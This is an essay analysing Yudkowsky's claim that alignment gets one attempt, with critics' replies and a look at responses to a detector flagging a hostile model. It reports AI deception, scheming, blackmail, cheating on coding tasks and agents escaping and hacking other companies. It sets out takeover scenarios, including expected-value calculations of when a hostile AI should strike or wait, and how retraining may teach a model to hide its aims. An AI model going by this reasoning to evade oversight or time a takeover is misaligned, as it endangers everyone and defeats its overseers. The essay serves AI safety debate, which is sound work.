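# Yudkowsky's "one chance" argument, and whether a detected misaligned AI could be stopped

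## What Yudkowsky claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that humanity gets only one attempt at making an AI safe if that AI is able to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He also claims that discovering an AI's hostile aims would not show anyone how to build a safe one, and that a system much smarter than the people watching it could defeat any attempt they made to stop it.

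Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and a superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Alignment means giving an AI aims that keep it from harming people even when it could. A misaligned system lacks such aims. Its overseers are the people who watch it and can correct it or shut it down, together with any tools or weaker AIs they use. A countermeasure is anything they do to stop a misaligned system, such as shutting it down, isolating it, retraining it or deleting it. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, so no engineer writes its aims in by hand. Interpretability research tries to work out from those numbers what the model is computing.

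Yudkowsky (2022) set out all three claims in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. He takes two premises for granted there and tells readers who doubt them to find another introduction. MIRI's 2025 edition of the list includes one. "Orthogonality" is the premise that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI is not automatically kind. "Instrumental convergence" is the premise that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to gain resources, improve itself and hide its aims until it is nearly sure of winning. MIRI's example is an imaginary machine that wants only paperclips and can turn people's atoms into them, though it does not hate people.

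### One attempt

Yudkowsky's central claim, in item 3 of the list, is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He gives examples of such a system rather than a threshold. It might be able to design molecular machinery and have its makers' permission to do so. It might be able to get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients for that machinery, or use hacked computers to build something smarter than itself. Or it might understand people well enough to manipulate them like machines and have any two-way channel to them. On this definition, whether a try is critical depends on what the system could do in its actual situation, including with any powers people have given it.

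Yudkowsky bases the claim on how people learn. He imagines that every time an AGI destroyed everything, humanity could go back four years and try again. He thinks people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. Without those retries, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". People can still learn from a warning shot, meaning a harmful or hostile act by an AI that fails or that people survive, but no one would be left to learn from the error that would teach them the most.

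Developers therefore cannot train a lethal system by letting it act, seeing whether it kills them, and correcting it afterwards. They have to make the corrections on systems too weak to be dangerous and rely on those corrections transferring to stronger ones. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that they will. Some problems may appear only at high levels of intelligence, or may return there after a patch had suppressed them. Killing the programmers and taking their place is a real option only for a system that expects to succeed, so a rehearsal with a weaker system can at best loosely resemble the real case. He also argues that time is limited, estimating that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks either the single try or the time limit alone would be a grave threat by historical standards.

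Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025) describes its main thesis as a prediction that whoever builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The book divides time into two periods, defined in its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Before is the period when an AI is not yet powerful enough to kill everyone, and After is the period when one or more superintelligences could do so if they preferred to. Developers must align an AI Before, and the alignment must then hold After. Yudkowsky and Soares separately mention the power to resist attempts at alignment, which an AI could presumably gain sooner than the power to kill everyone.

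Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the gap with a co-worker, Bob, whom someone is considering making dictator of the country. Making him mock dictator of a town would be a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. Similarly, an AI Before has no realistic option of killing everyone and does not believe it has one. Developers might try to fool it into believing it does, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that falling for a fake weapon would show the AI to be a weaker mind than the one that will hold a real weapon. They allow that a good enough theory of how minds work could let developers reason from one case to the other, but that theory would also be undergoing its first real test.

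Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in many areas but would have failed anyone who used it to send a payload at close to the speed of light. The only advance hints were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. The comparison shows that extensive evidence from one regime can mislead in another, but it doesn't show that AI is such a case. Critics dispute both how sharp the line between Before and After is and whether there is only one attempt after crossing it. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the claim to plans in which several superintelligences police one another, since that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

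### Detection is not a cure

Items 25 to 27 are about interpretability. Yudkowsky first complains that nobody knows what goes on inside these systems, and that attractive pictures of where a model directs its attention do not show whether it was planning to kill anyone. In item 26 he supposes that this research succeeds, and that developers discover an AGI's plan to kill them while it is still too weak to succeed.

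Yudkowsky thinks this would not save them, for two reasons. First, if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, refused to run the system, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world two years later with its own. Second, knowing that a medium-strength system is planning murder does not enable anyone to build a high-strength system that isn't. A worldwide halt would solve only the first problem. Detection has some value on this account, since a developer learns which system not to run, but Yudkowsky describes the result as no more than "dying with more dignity". The phrase echoes a post from two months earlier, on 1 April 2022, in which he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

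If developers had a detector that raised an alarm when a model appeared to have harmful thoughts or aims, they would be tempted to retrain the model until the alarm stopped. Yudkowsky warns against this in item 27, because such training rewards the model both for having fewer harmful thoughts and for having harmful thoughts that the detector misses.

### A smarter system cannot be checked or outplayed

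The remaining claim covers both inspection and open conflict. Yudkowsky writes in item 28 that an AGI smarter than its overseers in the domain where it works will consider options they never think of, so they cannot mentally go through the possibilities it examines or foresee the results of its output. Reading its plan would not let them predict those results either, because people only partly understand the world in which the plan would take effect. He adds in item 31 that a system that understands its own situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, including about how intelligent it is.

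Item 2 contains the list's best-known scenario for how an AI could win a conflict with humanity. The AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds self-replicating machines that spread through the air, enter people's bloodstreams and strike everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do, based on analyses of what molecular machinery is physically capable of. Nobody has built such machinery, so the scenario's plausibility depends on those analyses. But his claim requires only that there be some route, not necessarily this one, that a much smarter system could find and its overseers could not block.

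In item 36, Yudkowsky argues that isolating an AI can work only while it is relatively weak, because "the human operators are not secure systems". He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, because the game is simple and both sides can see all of it. But people understand human minds poorly, and those minds are open to illusion, hypnosis and mania. He compares the overseers to people of the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not know why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits physical laws they have never heard of.

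### What he does not claim

Yudkowsky says before his list begins that he is pessimistic about solving alignment in practice. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work. He also thinks human scientists could solve the problem without the textbook if they had a century and unlimited retries.

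Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that performed some enormous and useful task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for perfection or proof, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". This low standard makes his position more extreme in one respect, since he says that present methods will not meet even that.

He also grants, in item 3, that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems that will not kill them. Researchers could provoke future problems early, in the laboratory, to study them. According to item 13, this helps to the extent that they foresee all the dangerous problems, manage to produce them, and find solutions that still work later. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on a first try when they have robust tools and strong theories, but they think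 the field of AI has neither.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry is much older than the list. In a paper written in 1964 and published the following year, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Meeting that condition is the alignment problem. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, points out that writers quote this passage and pass over the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good saw much of the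 danger but drew the opposite practical conclusion from Yudkowsky's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to the modern claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that we probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. He also popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage", which here means the ability of one AI, or several, to disempower all humans if they try. Bostrom's reason differs slightly from Yudkowsky's, because a superintelligence that people could never remove would prevent further attempts even if it kept everyone alive.

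### How the claims depend on each other

The claim about detection depends on the fewest assumptions. It concerns a system still too weak to kill anyone, and it could be true even if overseers were smarter than every AI they dealt with, because shutting down a hostile system does not give them a safe one. It could also be true if humanity had unlimited attempts, but it would matter much less, since people could try a repair on the full-strength system and try another if it failed.

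The claim that humanity gets only one attempt requires an AI with the power to kill everyone. That power can come from position as well as intelligence. An AI no smarter than its makers might acquire it if they had put it in charge of enough weapons, factories and computers. The claim also requires every countermeasure to fail. If overseers could reliably stop a misaligned AI after it had turned on them, they would live to build another, and the attempt would not have been critical. Where people have not handed over that kind of power, the claim depends on a much smarter AI being able to defeat their efforts to stop it.

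Only the last claim, as worded, requires a system already smarter than its overseers, and it doesn't depend on the other two. If it were false, most of Yudkowsky's examples of a critical try would become dangerous accidents with survivors, and developers could act on a detector's alarm and successfully shut the system down. If he is instead wrong about detection, and reading a system's aims does show developers how to repair them, they would still have only one attempt, but they would have a method that had worked Before. The argument would then depend on whether that method also worked on the single attempt.

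### The conclusion that development should stop

In 2022 Yudkowsky did not think people could simply decide not to build AGI. He wrote in item 4 that if the powerful developers all held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He expected that somebody would have to align an AGI well enough for it to prevent all the others. In his 2023 essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for something close to that worldwide stop, an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs that would also bind governments and militaries.

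He and Soares take the same position in the book's supplement, where they write that Earth should back off from the problem entirely. They do not trust even an international body to run the project, because a realistic regulator shown many successful predictions probably could not tell that it still had to refuse. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI likewise expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present understanding or methods, and says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this.

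On 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the intervening months in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. In that time, AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. They called for "all hands on deck". The following month, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

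## Is there only one attempt?

The call for a worldwide stop depends heavily on the claim that humanity gets a single attempt. Yudkowsky usually makes that claim through examples and comparisons, so people can end up arguing about different parts of it without noticing. As a list of premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. At some point people will operate an AI, or a group of AIs, that could kill everyone if it tried. This is an empirical prediction. It would be false if people stopped building stronger AIs, or if the rest of the world stayed strong enough to defeat any of them.
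2. If such a system tries to kill everyone, nobody survives to make another attempt. This is close to a definition, because a system that people could beat would not satisfy the first premise.
3. Its aims must therefore keep it from trying, from the first moment when it could succeed. This follows from the first two premises for anyone who wants humanity to survive.
4. Every failure that developers learn from beforehand must come from a system that could not kill everyone. This is also close to a definition, since a fatal failure leaves no developers.
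5. A system that could kill everyone behaves differently from one that couldn't, in ways that matter for alignment. The two have different options by definition, but whether that changes their behaviour is an empirical matter.
6. With anything like present methods, what developers learn from weaker systems will not be enough to make the first lethal one safe. This is wholly empirical.

If all six are true, and misaligned AIs would have reasons to remove people, the first AI able to kill everyone will probably do it.

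The near-definitions establish very little by themselves. The philosopher Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if it were poisoned they wouldn't survive to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, since poison is so unlikely. A small, novel experiment beside a supervolcano could be a critical try for all of humanity and still be reasonable. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working first in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith takes the main worry to be that AI developers can't do this. Someone could agree that alignment has to work on the first critical try and still reject that worry.

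The example of Bob, a co-worker tried out as mock dictator of a town, shows why Yudkowsky and Soares distrust evidence from weaker AIs. Bob can't order the army to intimidate parliament during the trial, so he would behave the same way whether he was decent or was ambitious and patient. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that, unlike Bob's, an AI's mind may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and any successors it builds may work differently inside. To apply what they learned from the earlier mind, researchers would have to rely on an untested theory of how minds change.

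However, the problem exists even if the mind doesn't change. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (4 May 2026) compares it to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower may be exactly the same person both times, but can work out when stealing would be worthwhile.

### Could people avoid a critical try?

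Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. From then on, human survival depends on what the AIs choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms this advantage could take, some easier to prevent than others.

| Type of advantage | What it means | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from any other AI | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI |
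| Coordination | A group of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to work together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose power if a group of AIs all sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | Hardest to avoid, because stopping AIs from coordinating is not sufficient |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Notice and correct each bid for power before the next one |

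Carlsmith thinks people could keep any single AI from being able to take over, and should try to. The main threat to that plan is an AI that copies or improves itself so quickly that it outgrows everyone else. But the obvious way to restrain one very strong AI is to use others. A company might need a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker, and an army might need AI weapons to face an opponent that has them. If using other AIs becomes the only way to restrain a very strong AI, it and the AIs restraining it could together hold enough power to take over.

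Carlsmith considers this dependence likely, though not certain, if development continues. AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own and ordinary technology whose properties people can check might do part of the work. In some areas the defender may have the advantage. A group of AIs with enough combined power still couldn't conspire if they had no private way to communicate. Carlsmith thinks this might work as a defence against AIs somewhat smarter than people, but doubts it would work against highly superintelligent ones.

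AIs might also disempower people without conspiring. One could escape from a laboratory and copy itself across servers in one country, and another could do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People might have time to contain the first if the second escaped six months later, but perhaps not if it escaped within days. A war or a natural disaster could give many AIs the same opportunity at once, and one AI's open rebellion might encourage others to join.

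Yudkowsky does not expect a balance of power among superintelligences to protect anyone. He argues in *Irretrievability* that they would be clever enough to negotiate a deal that suited them all, and that none would spare humanity merely out of fear of upsetting the existing order. His argument assumes that none of the AIs negotiating cares about people, since one that did could bargain on their behalf. Yudkowsky and Soares assume this because, they say, nobody knows how to make any of the AIs care.

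People therefore have some control over whether the first premise holds. They have a reasonable chance of avoiding a world in which one AI could kill everyone, but a much poorer chance of avoiding one in which AIs could do so collectively, if superhuman AIs come to run much of the economy and the armed forces. Carlsmith adds that people might not know when the first critical try was happening, and that surviving it might only lead to another critical try with a stronger system.

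### Can developers learn enough beforehand?

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied to *AGI Ruin* in a 2022 post, *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He argued that Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

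In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky answers that he never held the second. He says people can learn from weaker AIs, but what they learn has to be enough for conditions they have not yet met. He complains that critics keep turning this into advice to ignore earlier systems and work everything out from pure theory, and he suggests renaming the idea "the Irretrievability Problem" to make it harder to misunderstand. A commenter who agreed with him gave the example of Alice asking whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to cover the rent. If Bob replies that selling paintings is how they pay the rent, he hasn't answered her question.

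Yudkowsky has the stronger case on the wording, since his 2022 list already granted that people can learn from weaker systems. But the wording doesn't settle how much information is enough. On that point, he mainly argues that no nonlethal test of a lethal superintelligence exists, and that the step from laboratory systems to a real one is much larger than the step from ground tests to flight, which has caused some space probes to fail. He supports this by arguing that engineers understand spacecraft much better than AI researchers understand their models. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't show how many of them careful preparation would catch. Several commenters said the essay made no progress on this disagreement.

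In the same comments, the alignment researcher Sam Marks proposed a different picture, in which each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe humanity could not recover from. Preparation with weaker AIs can substantially change that probability. This preparation could include alignment research, making the world harder to attack, and getting useful work out of the weaker AIs. The process repeats until a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that will manage the danger properly from then on.

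In a made-up example with five such rounds, each carrying a 10 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving all five is about 59 percent. If preparation halves the risk in every round, the chance rises to about 77 percent. Facing several critical rounds is worse than facing only one at the same risk, but it also means that good preparation helps more than once. Yudkowsky would object that nobody knows how to bring the risk of any round down to 10 percent.

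Another commenter observed that many hopeful plans involve handing safety research over to AIs. Under such a plan, "the first critical try" might mean the handover as a whole, the first moment when the AIs could win if they all conspired, or the superintelligence they later build. Developers could plausibly get direct evidence about how well an AI does safety research, but they would have much less evidence about a superintelligence that AI designed.

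### Does gradual progress give many chances?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks the division into Before and After is too sharp. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak (2025) argues that AI capabilities have grown exponentially but continuously, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. In his view, no single training run will turn a helpful assistant into an AI that destroys the world. He also argues that people using AIs for defence and for research on controlling AIs will become more capable as the AIs improve, and that harmful failures would become visible, and grow, well before any of them could kill everyone.

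Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that the gap is between failures people can learn from and the point where "failure kills the observer". Even if AI crosses that gap smoothly, a method that worked before it still has to work after it. His essay the following year makes the same point with a shoe company. Its founders can design and discard many shoes, but an ordinary start-up can't start over once it runs out of money. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, but still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return.

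Another commenter asked what would change smoothly between a time when people don't need to get alignment right and a time when they get only one try. The commenter thought it could be the probability that each new model is the one that matters. The number of tries seems unlikely to change smoothly, since it is hard to imagine an AI that kills everyone only after people have failed to align it three times.

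Barak accepted that AIs could eventually do unlimited damage if they all turned malicious at once, but he disputed how humanity would reach that point. In his version of the example, many generations of Bobs would become interns, then managers, then real mayors, and only much later rulers of the country. For disaster to arrive without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak expected that if things ended badly, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

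This is the strongest reply to the mock-dictator example, because Bob's test in a town is weak evidence mainly when it is his only test and everyone knows it is a test. A long career of real responsibility would be stronger evidence. It would be weaker if the Bobs learned from one another how to behave, or if the last promotion gave them a kind of power that none of the earlier jobs had.

The AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 and hacked other companies are the kind of visible failure that Barak predicted, but they do not show that people will learn enough from such failures. Barak allows that developers might see a series of growing failures, explain them away, and suffer a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, also expected continuous progress, but thought it would be too fast for the most useful kind of warning. If people repeatedly caught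 AIs that had schemed against their developer and taken over its data centre, he wrote in the discussion under Barak's post, developers would have several chances to learn how to control AIs at that level. But he did not expect people to catch one such AI before another did the same and won.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, make a similar case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They place Microsoft in the middle of a continuum between a powerless agent and one that could easily conquer the world, because nobody can simply switch Microsoft off but it couldn't wipe out humanity either. They also imagine people engineering their children to be smarter over many generations. The enhanced people might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but there would be many chances to notice problems and adjust before then. They add that OpenAI's language models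 became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general point by comparing AI to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist and so can't show whether slow growth helps. That is fair, but their own examples are limited too. Microsoft consists of people who would die along with everyone else, and enhanced children would grow up slowly enough for their parents to get to know them. The progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is better evidence because it concerns AI. It shows that repeated correction works on faults that users can see, in systems with no realistic prospect of taking over.

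Some critics also call the phrase "first try" confused. They argue that developers have already built fairly general AIs that cannot defeat humanity, and will build more. If the "first try" means the last system people make before losing control, "last try" would be more accurate. It might not be humanity's try at all if AIs had done much of the research. Yudkowsky means the first try under the conditions that matter. France, similarly, had fought Germany before 1940, but never with the weapons of that war. Calling it the last try is a useful reminder of how much practice people will have had, but it does not make the conditions more familiar. If AIs had done much of the research, people would already have been relying on the aims of those AIs.

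### Could any evidence count against the argument?

Barnett and colleagues' more basic complaint is that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in training, and people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its aims are. Barnett and colleagues say one could reason the same way about a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

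Barnett and colleagues also reject the evidence in the book's supplement, which includes blackmail by the model Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yudkowsky and Soares present such behaviour as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people do all of these things too, and that AIs do them rarely.

Whether an AI's drives are alien affects how likely it is to be misaligned. It matters less for whether people get a second attempt, since the mock dictatorship is a poor test of Bob even though he is an entirely human co-worker. The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to some premises more than others. Observation can't refute a premise that is close to a definition, and nobody should expect it to. A direct test of the claim that lessons from weaker AIs will not be enough would kill everyone if it went badly, but the claim has consequences that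 people can check earlier. If it is right, methods that work on one generation of models should often fail on later ones in ways their developers did not expect. Alignment methods that kept working across large and varied jumps in capability would be evidence against it.

Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change his opponents' expectations. One commenter named two possibilities. Models could almost never fail safety tests, and hardly ever lie in their written reasoning or delete a user's whole codebase, or researchers could fully explain GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019. The commenter admitted that probably neither would change their overall view, which partly supports the complaint. People who say that evidence would change their expectations but not their conclusion should explain what would change the conclusion.

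Someone can reject the book's argument without being complacent, as Erdil does. A year later, Patel (2026) hosted a conversation between him and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an explosion in AI progress would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that civilisation needed a sensible plan either way, but they disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones seem fairly nice.

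### Systems that hide too well to study

A commenter whom Barak addresses as Ryan raised a difficulty that applies even if progress is gradual. Suppose that schemers (AIs that hide misaligned aims while waiting for a chance to act on them) can go undetected above some capability level X, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then catch and study schemers only below X, but what they learn has to work all the way up to Y.

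The schemers that researchers catch may also be unrepresentative, since a schemer that has trouble hiding probably differs in important ways from one that doesn't. Studying systems just below X would reduce this problem, but researchers would miss many of those, so they could not be sure what a successful experiment meant. If a training method made the signs of scheming disappear, it might have removed the hostile aims, or it might have made the model slightly better at hiding them, which near X would be enough to escape notice.

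Better detection could raise X, the capability level at which a model can hide reliably, because better tools are harder to fool. Strengthening the world's defences, as Carlsmith recommends, would raise Y, the level at which takeover becomes possible. Raising Y would postpone the first critical try and give people more time. If nothing else changed, it would also widen the range of systems that hide successfully but cannot yet take over, so safety methods would have to work across a larger gap in capability. If X and Y were about equal, researchers could study systems quite similar to the first lethal one.

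Ryan called the case relatively pessimistic but not implausible. He said one way round it is to deliberately create schemers whose goals conflict with those of other AIs. Such a system has less reason to wait for its successors, and so more reason to take risks or accept a deal. He also expected practical problems, because strong models are expensive and researchers might have only a few different ones to study, perhaps in a great hurry. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion between AIs were among the hardest things to study, but thought that current and upcoming models would still yield useful insights, one of which might be that the problem is getting worse.

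Nobody knows where X is. Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AIs can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This is called evaluation awareness. A model would need something like it to hide an aim reliably, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has a hidden aim.

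### When would a hostile AI show itself early?

People would get a warning shot if a hostile AI attacked before it was likely to win. One commenter under Barak's post suggested that an AI with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected stronger AIs to come later and saw this as its best opportunity. A simple calculation shows how strong that expectation would have to be. The numbers are only illustrative, as is the assumption that the AI calculates in this way.

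A successful takeover counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The AI has a 10 percent chance of succeeding if it strikes now and a 95 percent chance if it waits, provided that people don't replace or alter it first. Striking now is therefore worth 0.10, and waiting is worth 0.95 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the probability that people replace or alter it first. The two are equal when *r* is about 0.89, so the AI strikes now only if it believes *r* is higher than that. If *r* is 0.80, waiting is still worth 0.19, almost twice as much as striking.

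An AI has more reason to wait if it thinks its successor might share its aims, because a takeover by the successor would then be nearly as good as its own. Suppose the successor also has a 95 percent chance of winning. Even an AI that was certain people would replace it should then wait if it saw more than about a 10.5 percent chance that the successor wanted the same things, since 0.95 × 0.105 is about 0.10, its chance of winning now. Models with similar training might easily think it at least that likely that they share aims. An AI whose successors won't share its aims is the most likely to reveal itself.

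An AI might also value a peaceful outcome. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to it, a failed attack is worth 0, and never attacking is worth 0.30, even if people later replace it. It then has no reason to attack with a 10 percent chance of success, but it still has a reason to attack with a 95 percent chance. Giving an AI something to lose could therefore prevent the attack that would probably fail and warn people, but not the one that would probably succeed. To prevent both, never attacking would have to be worth more than 0.95 to the AI.

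The AI would also choose when to make any early attack. An AI that expected a 95 percent chance of winning later, but thought people were as likely as not to replace it first, would wait until its current chance reached about 48 percent. People would survive that attack largely by luck. Another commenter under Barak's post imagined an AI that attacks when it puts its chance of winning at 23 percent. Its estimate rises by one percentage point a day, so it looks harmless for 22 days. If its developers could trick it into overestimating its chance by five points, it would attack on day 18, when its real chance was 18 percent, and they could study it if they won. The same trick would make an AI that waited for 99 percent attack when its real chance was already 94 percent.

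Barak objected that such models treat AI as a single entity. Many copies would be running, and several companies would have AIs of similar ability. Even if each correctly calculated whether to try to escape, people might detect some of the attempts. If 100 systems tried to escape and people had an independent 2 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one would be 87 percent. Copies of one AI may all use the same method, though, and if it fools the overseers once, it may fool them every time. The number of systems is still the best reason to expect warning shots even from hostile AIs that calculate well, and it is a stronger reason when the systems differ from one another.

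### Christiano and Irving in late 2026

Christiano has become much more worried that the danger could arrive soon. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He uses "takeover" to mean that AIs pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he did not equate a takeover with everyone dying, so his estimates are not directly comparable with Yudkowsky's claim about extinction.

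In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026) on 16 November, Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will solve the problem while AI progress is accelerating.

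That is close to Yudkowsky's view of how ready present methods are, even though Christiano accused him of ignoring what people could learn. But Christiano still hopes that people and AIs will learn what they need as they go. Mowshowitz (2026) comments in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined a decade earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano's reasons for the earlier date include hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

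Christiano now wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its work and carry on. In one of the Toronto lectures he said that "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should slow down now so that they can slow down later. He wants time to use the intermediate period his side of the debate has always counted on. He thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, so even if gradual progress gives people many chances to learn, they may have very little time to use them.

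Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave an even higher estimate the month before. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in TIME on 3 October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He believes that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He argues that an AI would need only four types of skill to kill everyone, which *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, lists as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination between agents. Irving thinks these are very close to abilities companies deliberately train for.

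Irving uses his 50 percent, which he does not claim is precise, to express that several of the most basic disagreements about AI remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. This resembles the one-attempt argument, but it concerns what people can learn in time as well as whether they survive. The event that showed whether Barak or Yudkowsky was right about transfer might also be one that people could not recover from. Irving therefore wants people to pause AI development now, without waiting for the two sides to agree.

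## What follows if a tool shows that a system wants to kill its operators

Proof that a particular AI was hostile might change more minds than another argument about AI in general. Yudkowsky claims that such proof would not save anyone by itself. We can test this claim by working through what the developer could do after a detector raises an alarm about a model.

The options depend on whether the tool detects the danger early, while people can still switch the system off, or late, when the system is already smarter than its overseers.

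| Response | If the alarm is early | If the alarm is late |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Development continues, and a later version may be too strong to stop | The system acts when it is ready |
| Delete the system | Removes that system, but competitors keep building | Works only if the system cannot prevent it and has not copied itself elsewhere |
| Study it | Fairly safe, but researchers may not know what to look for | The system may mislead the people studying it |
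| Retrain it | May repair its aims, or teach it to hide them | The same, with a system better at hiding them |
| Stop everywhere | Keeps competitors from building another, if governments can enforce it | Also requires people to switch off every copy already running |

A warning that comes after the system can outthink its operators helps only if some countermeasure still works on it, and Yudkowsky denies that any would. An earlier warning is a better test of his claim about detection, because item 26 of *AGI Ruin* already assumes that the AI is too weak to carry out its plan.

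### Ignoring the alarm

A developer might ignore an alarm because it could be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the systems a developer trains are hostile, and that the detector raises an alarm for 90 percent of the hostile systems and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 45 of the 50 hostile ones and about 47 of the 950 harmless ones would set off the alarm. A system that sets it off would therefore have only a 49 percent chance of being hostile.

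A manager who dismissed the tool's finding as "probably nothing" would be right slightly more than half the time. That would be a terrible reason to run the system, but it is enough to start an argument about whether to run it.

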